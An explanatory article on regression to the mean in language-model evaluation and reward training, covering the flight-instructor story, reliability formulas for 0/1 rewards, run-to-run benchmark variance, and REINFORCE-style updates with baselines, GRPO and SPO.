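# Regression to the mean when single sampled outputs are rewarded or penalised

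## Why a bad output is often followed by a better one

Regression to the mean occurs when a case selected for an extreme score tends to score nearer the average when measured again. It happens wherever scores depend partly on chance, as a language model's do, because each answer is a random draw from the many the model could have given. Someone who penalises a model after a bad answer will therefore often see a better one next, and may credit the penalty with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Someone who rewards a good answer may see a worse one next and conclude that the reward did harm.

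In the simplest case, a developer asks a model to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. The function fails an automatic test, and the developer penalises the model, for example with a training step that makes that answer less likely. The developer then sets the same task again and the new function passes, which raises the question of what effect the penalty had.

The penalty may have taught the model something about dates, or it may have done nothing. The developer would have seen the same sequence of failure, penalty and success either way.

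### One draw and the rate behind it

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer ends. A sampled output, or rollout, is one answer produced this way in response to a prompt, which is the question or task. If the prompt asks for a date function, two outputs can diverge at a single early token and end up as quite different functions, only one of which handles leap years. Users can turn the randomness down, and at the lowest setting the software always takes the most probable token, which removes most of the variation. Training by reward needs the variation because it works by favouring some answers over others.

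A grader gives each output a score, called the reward. The grader can be a test suite, a program that checks the final answer, a second model that imitates human ratings, or a person. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure unless stated otherwise.

The developer cares instead about the success rate p, the probability that the current model succeeds on the prompt. Suppose p is 0.6 for the date function. A single reward is either 0 for a failure, which understates p, or 1 for a success, which overstates it.

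Suppose the developer draws 100 outputs for this prompt, and one more after each of them, without any penalty, reward or change to the model. On average, 60 of the first outputs succeed and 40 fail, with 24 of the failures followed by a success and 24 of the successes followed by a failure. If the developer had penalised every failure and the penalty had no effect, 24 penalties would still have been followed by an improvement, and none by a deterioration, because a failure already has the lowest possible score, 0. If the developer had rewarded every success, also without effect, 24 rewards would have been followed by a deterioration and none by an improvement. The second 100 outputs would also contain 60 successes on average.

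The chance of success is 0.6 whether the previous output failed or succeeded, so a failure does not make a success "due". The next output is better only by comparison with the bad one that the developer singled out. Outputs drawn just *before* a failure also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and the penalty cannot have caused this because it came afterwards.

### Regression to the mean

The date function is an extreme case because there is only one prompt, so all the variation is luck. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* simulates the same kind of case with 25 people who each predict 12 flips of a fair coin. Most get between 5 and 8 right, and one gets 10. The best forecast for that person's next 12 predictions is 6 correct, the same as for everybody else.

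Luck usually explains only part of an extreme result. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes regression to the mean as universal wherever two paired measurements do not correlate perfectly, and gives the example of a midterm test and a final exam. A student with an extremely high midterm score is probably a good student who also had a good day. The student is still good at the final but, on average, does not have the same luck again, so the second score tends to fall part of the way back towards the class average.

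A model that fails on a prompt may have had bad luck, or the prompt may be hard for it, in which case it will probably fail again. The failures from a mixed set of prompts include both kinds, and only the bad luck goes away on a second draw. The larger the share of luck in the scores, the further they move back toward the mean, and a short formula gives the distance. That share can be large with one draw per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1.

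### The flight instructors

The best-known case of the error comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who taught flight instructors in the Israeli Air Force. *Quotation: Kahneman on Contingencies* (2012), available on PubMed Central, reprints his account from the autobiography he wrote for his 2002 Nobel prize. Kahneman had just told the instructors that praise teaches a skill better than punishment does, and one of the most experienced of them objected. The instructor said that cadets generally did worse on the next attempt after he praised them for a clean aerobatic manoeuvre, and generally did better after he screamed at them for a bad one, and that he had often done both. He concluded that punishment works and reward does not.

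The instructor's observation was accurate, and Kahneman and Tversky explain it in their 1973 paper *On the Psychology of Prediction*. A pilot's performance varies from one attempt to the next, and skill grows so slowly that learning accounts for hardly any of the difference between two successive manoeuvres. An exceptionally clean manoeuvre was therefore probably due in part to luck, and the next one was likely to be worse whatever the instructor did. Likewise, the manoeuvre after an exceptionally bad one was likely to be better.

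The instructor's inference failed because he praised unusually good manoeuvres and screamed after unusually bad ones. In either case, the next attempt was likely to be closer to average even if the feedback had no effect. Kahneman's summary is that "we are statistically punished for rewarding others and rewarded for punishing them".

To show this, he had each participant throw two coins at a target behind them, without any feedback, so nobody was praised or shouted at between throws. Those who did best on the first throw mostly did worse on the second, and those who did worst mostly improved.

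What the instructor lacked was a comparison. *Causal illusions in the classroom*, which treats the same kind of mistake among teachers, uses an index called delta p for how strongly an outcome depends on an action:

Δp = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action)

The first term is the probability of the outcome when the action takes place, and the second is its probability when the action does not. If they are equal, the action makes no difference.

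The index can still mislead if it uses the wrong comparison cases, as the date function shows. Suppose the action is a penalty and the outcome is an improvement on the previous output. Improvement follows 60 per cent of penalties. If the developer penalises every failure, the only unpenalised outputs are successes, which already have a reward of 1 and can't be improved on. The index is then 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, a high value even though the penalty had no effect. The right comparison is with failures that the developer didn't penalise. Successes also follow 60 per cent of those, so the index drops to zero. An instructor who shouts after every bad manoeuvre can't make this comparison, because he never sees what follows a bad manoeuvre when he doesn't shout.

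People who know the statistics also overlook regression. Kahneman and Tversky gave a version of the flight-school problem to graduate students in psychology, who had almost certainly learned about regression in their courses. In this version, the instructors had adopted a policy of praise on psychologists' advice, then complained that performance fell after praise. None of the students who answered suggested regression. They proposed that praise might not work on pilots or might make them overconfident, and some doubted that the instructors had observed correctly. In another problem, the students had to give a range for the true IQ of a randomly selected person who had scored 140 on a test with random error. Since 140 is far above average, the true value is probably lower. Yet 73 of 108 students centred their range on 140, as if the error were as likely to have lowered the score as raised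 it.

The story comes from a remark in a lecture room, although *The Regression Effect*, a page of teaching notes from Duke University, presents it as a study of punishment and reward in the Israeli Air Force. The notes also give the mistake its usual name, "the regression fallacy". Neither the 1973 paper nor the autobiography gives a count of manoeuvres. In the paper the instructors complain only about praise, while in the autobiography the instructor also defends screaming. The statistical argument does not need the counts, but nobody can tell from the story how much of what the instructors saw was regression.

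The argument shows only that the instructor's experience could not settle whether punishment works. In a controlled experiment, *The impact of reward and punishment on skill learning depends on task demands* (Steel, Silson and colleagues, 2016) found that punishment improved performance on a sequence-learning task and impaired it on a force-control task. An instructor who looked only at what happened after he shouted could form the same opinion of shouting from either task.

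### Leaders whose subordinates performed at random

Reward and punishment can seem to have effects even on something that cannot learn. Suppose someone tosses a handful of pennies, punishes those that land tails and rewards those that land heads. On average, half of the punished pennies land heads on the next toss, and half of the rewarded ones land tails. A language model that receives no training between two draws, and has no record of the first draw in its prompt, is like a penny, though usually a biased one.

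*Punishment Without Cause* (Notz, Boschman and Bruning, 2001) describes a field experiment in which leaders could reward and punish subordinates whose performance was entirely random, so nothing a leader did could affect it. The experiment tested Kahneman and Tversky's hypothesis that leaders who do not understand regression will falsely learn that punishment works better than reward, and so come to prefer it.

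The results supported this only in part. Leaders' behaviour over time depended on how able they believed the subordinate was. Leaders who thought the subordinate highly able punished more over time but kept rewards about the same. Those who thought the subordinate had low ability kept punishments the same and reduced rewards, but this second pattern was not statistically significant.

If regression alone drove the leaders' behaviour, their beliefs about ability should not have mattered, since chance produced the performance in both groups. Yet as the hypothesis predicts, punishment increased relative to reward in both patterns, because punishments grew in one and rewards shrank in the other. This is weak support, since one of the two patterns was not statistically significant. The finding also concerns how much leaders rewarded and punished, and a leader can punish more without having concluded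 that punishment works. For example, a leader who expects a lot of a subordinate may be angrier at a bad result.

Luck can lead people to believe they have an ability. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports a series of coin-flip experiments. In the fifth, participants who happened to predict coin flips correctly expected to predict better in future. The estimated effect of past success on the number of correct predictions they expected was 4.02. The effect was 0.29 for participants who chose which of two coins to flip and −0.91 for those who flipped one coin and watched, neither reliably different from zero. Participants treated luck as skill mainly when the task resembled one that requires skill. Writing a date function is also that kind of task, so a developer who watches a model fail and then succeed will be tempted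 to think it learned from the failure.

### The judgement and the training

With a language model, the mistake can enter at two places, one of which is the developer's judgement. *Regression Effects*, a text on experiments with AI programs, imagines a Dr. X who runs a program on 100 test problems and then modifies it. To avoid another 100 runs, and because he wants a stringent test, he tries the new version only on the ten problems where the old one did worst. If the scores depend partly on luck, the new version will tend to do better on those ten even if the modification did nothing. If the modification is a training run, the gain the developer reports may likewise be partly or wholly an artefact of how he chose the problems, though his mistake doesn't change the model itself.

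Luck can also affect the training itself, because the training algorithm updates the model using the same lucky and unlucky rewards that the developer sees. A sound method may fail on a prompt that the model usually solves, and a poor one may reach the right answer by chance. If such accidents cancel out over many outputs, training can succeed even while the developer misjudges how well it is going. If they do not cancel out, or if someone uses the lucky scores to choose which outputs the model trains on, chance can shape what the model becomes. The penalty on the date function therefore raises two questions: how much of the improvement after it would have appeared without it, and whether the bad luck in that one failed output misled only the developer or also affected the training.

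## How large the change is when nothing has been learned

The improvement that would follow a penalty even if the model had learned nothing depends on the model's average success rate and on how much that rate varies between prompts. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 per cent of a set of prompts. If its success rate is 0.6 on every prompt, as with the date function, a second output on a failed prompt succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If it instead always solves six prompts in ten and never solves the other four, a second output on a failed prompt always fails. Most sets fall between these two cases, and a number called the reliability measures where a set falls between them.

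### Reliability

A developer draws one output for each prompt in a large set. Each reward is a sum of three parts:

reward = μ + a + e

The overall mean μ is the average success rate over all prompts. The lasting prompt effect a is the difference between a prompt's success rate p and that average, so p = μ + a. The rest of the reward, e, is chance. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the model's success rate on one prompt is 0.8, so a is 0.3. A success on this prompt has a reward of 1, so e is 0.2. A failure has a reward of 0, so e is −0.8. Successes are four times as common as failures, so e averages zero over many draws.

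The variance of the rewards, which is their average squared distance from the mean, splits into a part from a and a part from e. Reliability, written ρ, is the share that comes from a:

ρ = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e))

Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, give the same definition for psychological tests, with a person in place of the prompt.

Now the developer draws a second output for every prompt from the same model. The lasting effect a is the same as before, while e is new and independent of its earlier value. The two rewards for a prompt have only a in common, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, equals Var(a). The best straight-line prediction of the second reward from the first has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the first reward, and that ratio is ρ. Hence

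E[second reward | first reward = r] = μ + ρ(r − μ)

where the left-hand side is the average second reward among prompts whose first reward was r. On average, a fraction ρ of the first reward's distance from the mean remains on the second draw, and the fraction 1 − ρ disappears.

Revelle and Condon apply the equation to trainee pilots whose flying scores have a mean of 50, a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 and a reliability of 0.5. A trainee who scores 75.6, which is 25.6 above the mean, should score about 62.8 next time. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 75.6 is the lowest score in the best tenth, not the average of that tenth as they describe it. The average is about 85 and would fall to about 68, a larger drop.

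According to *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, the straight line gives the exact average only when the relation between true and observed scores is linear, as it is for normally distributed scores. A reward of 0 or 1 always meets this condition, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a reward of 0 or 1, the total variance is μ(1 − μ) whatever the mix of prompts. Since p and a differ only by the constant μ, they have the same variance, and the reliability becomes

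ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ))

Setting r to 0 and then to 1 in the prediction equation gives the expected success rate on a redraw:

after a failure: μ(1 − ρ)

after a success: μ + ρ(1 − μ)

Counting outcomes gives the same result. A prompt with success rate p produces a failure followed by a success with probability (1 − p)p, which averages μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) over the whole set. Dividing by 1 − μ, the share of first outputs that fail, gives μ(1 − ρ) as the success rate of second outputs among prompts whose first output failed.

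Failed prompts therefore seem to gain μ(1 − ρ), and successful ones seem to lose (1 − μ)(1 − ρ). The two changes are equal only when μ is 0.5. For a strong model with μ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, failed prompts rise from 0 to 0.45, while successful ones fall only from 1 to 0.95. A penalty that has no effect therefore appears to help a lot, and a reward that has no effect appears to do slight harm. For a weak model with μ = 0.1 and the same ρ, failed prompts gain only 0.05 and successful ones lose 0.45.

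The mean in these formulas is the mean of the set the prompt came from. *Kelley's Paradox* (Wainer, 2000) explains that in the prediction equation Truman Kelley published for educational tests in 1927, an examinee's score moves towards the average of their own group. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with μ = 0.9, and half are hard, with μ = 0.2, and that ρ is 1/3 within each half. A failed easy prompt succeeds on a redraw 60 per cent of the time and a failed hard one 13 per cent. A developer who pools them gets μ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.66, since the gap between easy and hard now counts as a lasting difference between prompts, and predicts 19 per cent for any failed prompt. That is correct for the failed prompts as a whole, eight ninths of which are hard, but far too low for an easy one.

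### Evenly spread and polarised success rates

Suppose the success rates p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mean is 1/2 and the variance of p is 1/12. The total variance is 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. Out of 600 prompts, 300 fail on the first draw and 300 succeed. On the second draw, 100 of the 300 that failed succeed, and 200 of the 300 that succeeded do so again. If the developer penalised every failure and rewarded every success, and this had no effect on the model, the success rate would still seem to rise from 0 to 0.33 on the penalised prompts and fall from 1 to 0.67 on the rewarded ones. The average over all 600 would still be 0.5.

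More failures make the estimate lower but never bring it to zero. The even spread is one member of the Beta family, a set of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this family to model how a language model's success rate varies across problems. The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β) and the reliability is 1/(α + β + 1), which for the even spread, Beta(1, 1), gives 1/2 and 1/3 as before. The family is convenient because it is easy to update. After u successes in m draws on one prompt, the distribution for that prompt's success rate is Beta(α + u, β + m − u), with mean

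(α + u) / (α + β + m)

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits α and β for each language model over 57 problems and then updates the estimate for each problem in this way. Starting from the even spread, the estimated chance of success after eight failures in a row is 1/10. Out of 900 such prompts, about 100 would fail all eight times, and about 10 of those would succeed on the ninth draw. A developer who introduced a new training method after the eighth failure could easily credit it with solving about ten prompts that the model had failed every time before.

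A language model's success rates are often spread unevenly across prompts. In a polarised set, the model solves most prompts either nearly always or hardly ever. Beta(0.2, 0.2) describes such a set. Its mean is also 0.5, but about two thirds of the prompts have a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with one fifth when the rates are evenly spread. The reliability is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. A prompt that failed once succeeds on a redraw only about 14 per cent of the time, so the artefact is less than half as large as it is with evenly spread rates. After eight failures, a prompt succeeds on a redraw about 2 per cent of the time.

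Dropping the prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves lowers ρ. If the remaining success rates are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, ρ is about 0.05. The model then solves a failed prompt on a redraw 47 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a prompt picked at random from the same set.

### Measured reliability

Measuring ρ takes at least two outputs per prompt, because with only one, the variance of the rewards is μ(1 − μ) whether the model's rewards vary between outputs on every prompt or are perfectly consistent on each. ρ is the correlation between the first and second rewards on the same prompt, which statisticians often call the intraclass correlation.

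In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of variance in single rewards that was not due to chance. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. After they excluded two models whose settings were not comparable, the median share was 0.744, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95, so chance supplied about a quarter of the variance for the median model. The results were strongly polarised. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of the problems. The Beta distribution they fitted for DeepSeek-V3.2 had parameters 0.17 and 0.18, close to the polarised example.

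Agents, which search the web and use other tools over many steps, can be less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from the benchmarks GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Reliability ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES.

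The last two columns below apply the formulas for 0 and 1 to some of these measurements.

| Model and benchmark | Measured by | μ | ρ | Success after a failure | Success after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo, LeetCode | Zhou and colleagues | 0.347 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, LeetCode | Zhou and colleagues | 0.487 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, LeetCode | Zhou and colleagues | 0.812 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
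| GPT-4o with search, GAIA Level 3 | Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.066 | 0.304 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 3 | Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.442 | 0.629 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.773 | 0.496 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The apparent gain from a useless penalty ranges from 2 to 39 percentage points. Low reliability alone does not make the gain large. GPT-4o has the lowest reliability in the table, but its failed questions gain only 5 points because it seldom succeeds at GAIA Level 3. Its rare successes are more misleading, since their average score falls from 1 to 0.35 on a redraw. Level 3 has only 26 questions, so the figures in these two rows are rough.

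### Where the chance comes from

In most of these measurements, chance comes mainly from random decoding, which draws an output token by token. ρ therefore depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and point out that the variance due to chance shrinks towards zero as the temperature does. Researchers who draw many outputs per problem usually set it between 0.6 and 1.0. Reliability on the same problems would probably be lower at those temperatures, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. For agents, the environment is another source of chance. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow website could turn a success into a failure and lower ρ without any change in the model.

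An inconsistent grader also lowers ρ. If success rates are evenly spread, as before, and the grader reverses its verdict at random on one output in ten, the variance of the prompts' reward rates shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64. The total variance stays at 1/4, so ρ drops from 0.33 to 0.21, and failed prompts now seem to rise to 0.39.

Language models that grade other models' outputs are often at least this erratic. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, its most consistent judge on the MTBench benchmark, gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), one judge scored 312 unchanged outputs three times each and gave the same score every time for 68.6 per cent of them. Some of this inconsistency again comes from random decoding, here by the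 judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance in repeated scores, depending on the judge, to the judge's temperature of 0.7.

An error that the grader repeats every time causes no regression. If a test suite contains a wrong expected answer, it rejects every correct output for that prompt, so the reward stays at 0 and the error becomes part of the lasting prompt effect. Revelle and Condon warn that the same is true when people are measured, because a "true score" is only a long-run average and includes any constant bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* found judges that scored consistently but too harshly or too leniently, each in its own way, so high reliability is not evidence that a grader is right.

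Some variation remains even at temperature zero, the lowest setting. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the total. The order depends on the hardware and, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, on which other requests the computer processes in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change.

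Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 percentage points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with the more precise 32-bit format. On MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was 1.04 points.

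The effect on ρ depends on how the developer repeats the test. If the test runs on one machine with the same batch each time, the model gives the same output and ρ is 1. On a shared service where the batches change, rounding differences act as random noise and lower ρ.

### How far whole benchmark scores move

A benchmark score is an average over N prompts, and chance in the single rewards makes it vary from run to run. If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs is

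√(μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) / N)

This is 4.1 percentage points for 100 prompts with evenly spread success rates, and 2.7 points for the polarised set. It cannot exceed 5 points for any mix of 100 prompts.

Recent measurements mostly fall within such limits. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, ran each version of the model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90 per cent of the results varied by less than 1 point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, shows that individual results can change while the average stays steady. Ten models each attempted 28 tasks five times, and in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task the result switched between pass and fail at least once. The standard deviation of the mean score was only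 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found much more movement in 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent varied between runs, and so did the grader, which wrote new criteria for each task every time. Even so, 5.4 is above the limit of 4.7 points that the formula allows for independent draws with this mean and number of tasks. With 23 runs the excess could be due to chance, but independent draws would come close to the limit only if all 95 tasks were about equally hard, which is unlikely. More probably, something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a temporarily unavailable tool.

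Repeated runs of an unchanged model on the same tasks have the same expected score, so any difference between them is due to chance and regression to the mean is complete. A developer who saw the 57.9 per cent run, made a change that had no effect and ran the benchmark again would expect about 69.4 per cent, an apparent gain of 11.5 points. An apparent loss can occur just as easily. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), which rates models on programming contests as if they were human competitors, MiniMax-M2 scored 1832 points on its first run and 1503 on its second, on the same problems.

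### When there is no regression

Regression occurs only when both selection and chance are present. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for medical researchers, notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only a subgroup they chose by its first measurement.

Without selection, the gains and losses cancel. On average, a share μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) of all prompts goes from failure to success, and the same share goes from success to failure. For the strong model with μ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, 1,000 prompts would include 100 failures, of which 45 turn into successes, and 900 successes, of which 45 turn into failures. A developer who compares the average over all 1,000 prompts before and after sees no change apart from ordinary variation between runs. The same holds for a random subset, or for one chosen by topic, since the topic does not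 depend on whether the first output was lucky. *Regression Effects* suggests choosing Dr. X's ten problems by ranking all 100 by their first score and taking every tenth, so that good and bad luck are both represented.

If chance plays no part in the outputs, the reliability ρ is 1 and selecting prompts by their results causes no regression to the mean. Each prompt gets the same result when it is sampled again, so any change after a penalty must have another cause. Qwen-Turbo came close to this in the LeetCode data, with a reliability of 0.95.

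The formulas also assume that the two draws are independent and have the same success rate. If a service stores its first answer and returns it again, the draws are not independent, and the developer would see no regression even if the model were erratic. A provider that replaces the model between draws without saying so breaks the assumption of an equal success rate, and the scores may then change for a reason other than luck or the penalty.

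## What one rewarded or penalised output does to the model

The calculations so far assumed that the penalty has no effect. A real training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes token probabilities. The change after a single output is usually tiny compared with regression to the mean. The reward behind each change may also be partly luck, so training works only if lucky and unlucky rewards cancel out over many updates.

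### The update

Many methods for training language models by reward build on REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The probability of output y given prompt x is π(y | x). One update takes four steps:

1. The model generates an output y for the prompt x.
2. The grader gives y a reward r.
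3. The training program subtracts a reference value b, the baseline, from r. The difference r − b is the advantage.
4. The program changes the parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), points in the direction that raises the log-probability of the output y fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, which makes y more likely, and a negative advantage does the reverse. The learning rate η scales the step.

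The update uses the logarithm partly because the probability of a whole text is a product of token probabilities, which makes it very small. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) gives the example of a nine-word sentence, which has a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹ if all 32,000 words in the model's vocabulary are equally likely. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and the same advantage multiplies every term. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this kind of training works on the whole response, not on the next token. So if a date function fails only on leap years, the update lowers the probability of its correct lines too. Those lines recover only because they also appear in other outputs that succeed.

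### Why a lucky reward does not bias the update

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) r(y) over all possible outputs. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and hence ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting this into the sum gives

∇E[r] = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[r ∇ log π(y | x)]

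The right-hand side is the average of r ∇ log π over the model's own outputs. So each update without a baseline uses only one output, but on average it follows the gradient of the expected reward. If an output's reward is partly random, the same argument holds with r(y) as that output's average reward.

The baseline doesn't affect this average, because

E[b ∇ log π(y | x)] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

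The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as b does not depend on the output y. The baseline can differ between prompts and can be calculated from the rewards of earlier outputs. A baseline that depends on y can change the expected update. For example, if b equals the output's own reward, every update is zero.

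A single output thus gives an unbiased estimate of the right direction, though luck in that output makes the estimate noisy.

### One penalty and one reward

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, one right and one wrong, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of the right one, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. The model starts at θ = 0, where p is 0.5. The developer trains it with a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, no baseline and a learning rate of 0.1, but records the answers as scores of 1 and 0.

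| | Penalty after a wrong answer | Reward after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient of log π | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in θ | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| New success rate | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| Score before the update | 0 | 1 |
| Expected score after it | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| Apparent effect | +0.5125 | −0.4875 |
| Regression to the mean | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Learning | +0.0125 | +0.0125 |

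Both updates improve the model by the same amount, but a developer who compares each answer with the next will see a much better answer after the penalty and a much worse one after the reward. Learning accounts for about 2 per cent of the apparent gain from the penalty. After the reward, regression to the mean outweighs the improvement from learning, so the developer sees none of it.

The two updates are equal in size only when p is 0.5. At p = 0.9, rewarding a right answer raises θ by 0.01, while penalising a wrong one raises it by 0.09. But right answers are nine times as common, so over many outputs rewards and penalties contribute equally to the rise in θ in this simple model.

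### Many small updates

Every update in the two-answer model helps, but real updates often do harm because a poor method can succeed by luck and a sound one can fail. Suppose θ instead sets how often the model chooses a sound method, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, over a poor one, which succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The model starts by choosing each method half the time, and the rewards and learning rate are as before.

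| Method and result | Probability | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method succeeds | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Poor method fails | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Sound method fails | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Poor method succeeds | 0.1 | −0.05 |

One update in five makes the model less likely to choose the sound method. The average change is +0.03, which equals the learning rate times the gradient of the expected reward, as the proof requires. The standard deviation is 0.04, so the noise in a single update is larger than the signal.

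Averaging reduces the noise. If the training program averages nine outputs before it changes the parameters, the chance of a step in the wrong direction drops from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. A series of small steps has much the same effect, because after n steps the useful part of the total change has grown roughly in proportion to n and the random part only in proportion to √n. In the two-answer model, an average gain of 0.0125 is small compared with the variation in a score that is either 0 or 1, but after roughly 65 to 70 updates the success rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

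Variance also limits how large a step can safely be. With a learning rate of 10 instead of 0.1, one unlucky output would move θ from 0 to −5. The model would then choose the sound method only 0.7 per cent of the time, so it would seldom produce the outputs that could correct the mistake.

Practical systems therefore take small steps and average over many outputs. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, at a learning rate of one millionth, with about 256 outputs per update. They also used clipping to remove the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28 per cent or lower it by more than 20 per cent before the model generates new outputs.

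Average reward can reveal such gradual learning, but a before-and-after comparison of single outputs can't. Training generates new outputs for every batch, so if the prompts are randomly selected, the batch's average reward is an unbiased estimate of the model's current success rate. With one output on each of 2,048 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.1 percentage points. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent would be hard to explain by chance, even though most of the individual changes from failure to success would still be regression to the mean.

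### Baselines and training with one output per prompt

A baseline changes individual updates without changing their average. In the two-answer model at p = 0.5, now with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, using no baseline means that a right answer raises θ by 0.05 and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. With a baseline of 0.5, either answer raises θ by 0.025. With a baseline of 2, which is higher than either reward, a right answer lowers θ by 0.05 and a wrong one raises it by 0.1. The average change is +0.025 in all three cases, but with a baseline of 2, half of the updates make the right answer less likely.

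Xu and Ding describe the expected reward, which is the success rate when rewards are 0 or 1, as the baseline that minimises variance. This is exact only if the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward. In the two-answer model the variance of the update is proportional to

p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)²

so the best baseline is 1 − p, which equals the success rate only at 0.5. At p = 0.9, using the success rate makes the updates noisier than using no baseline at all. For real models the success rate is still a reasonable choice, and the practical difficulty is estimating it.

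A common solution is to generate several outputs for the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) generates only one output per prompt at each step and takes the baseline from that prompt's history. Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times. Suppose it succeeds five times, so the estimated success rate is 0.625. The first output in training then has an advantage of −0.625 if it fails and 0.375 if it succeeds. SPO updates the estimate only after calculating the advantage, so the baseline does not depend on the output. Older results lose weight with each update, and they lose it faster when the model has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt. At the fastest rate Xu and Ding allow, one failure lowers the estimate from 0.625 to 0.547.

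Eight outputs give only a rough estimate of a prompt's success rate, so the estimate is subject to regression to the mean. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.8 has about a one in six chance of eight successes out of eight. If that happens, the baseline is 1, and the next output's advantage is 0 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The average advantage is then negative even though the model has not become worse. The expected update is still correct because the baseline drops out of it, so the luck in those eight outputs only adds variance.

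Different prompts call for different changes to the model, so 2,048 outputs give a less noisy estimate of the average gradient when each answers a different prompt than when there are eight for each of 256 prompts, provided the baselines are equally good. Xu and Ding compared SPO and GRPO with these numbers of prompts and outputs on five mathematics competitions, measuring the average accuracy of single answers and the accuracy of the most frequent answer among 32.

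| Model | Accuracy of single answers (%) | Accuracy of the most frequent answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| After GRPO | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| After SPO | 56.0 | 63.8 |

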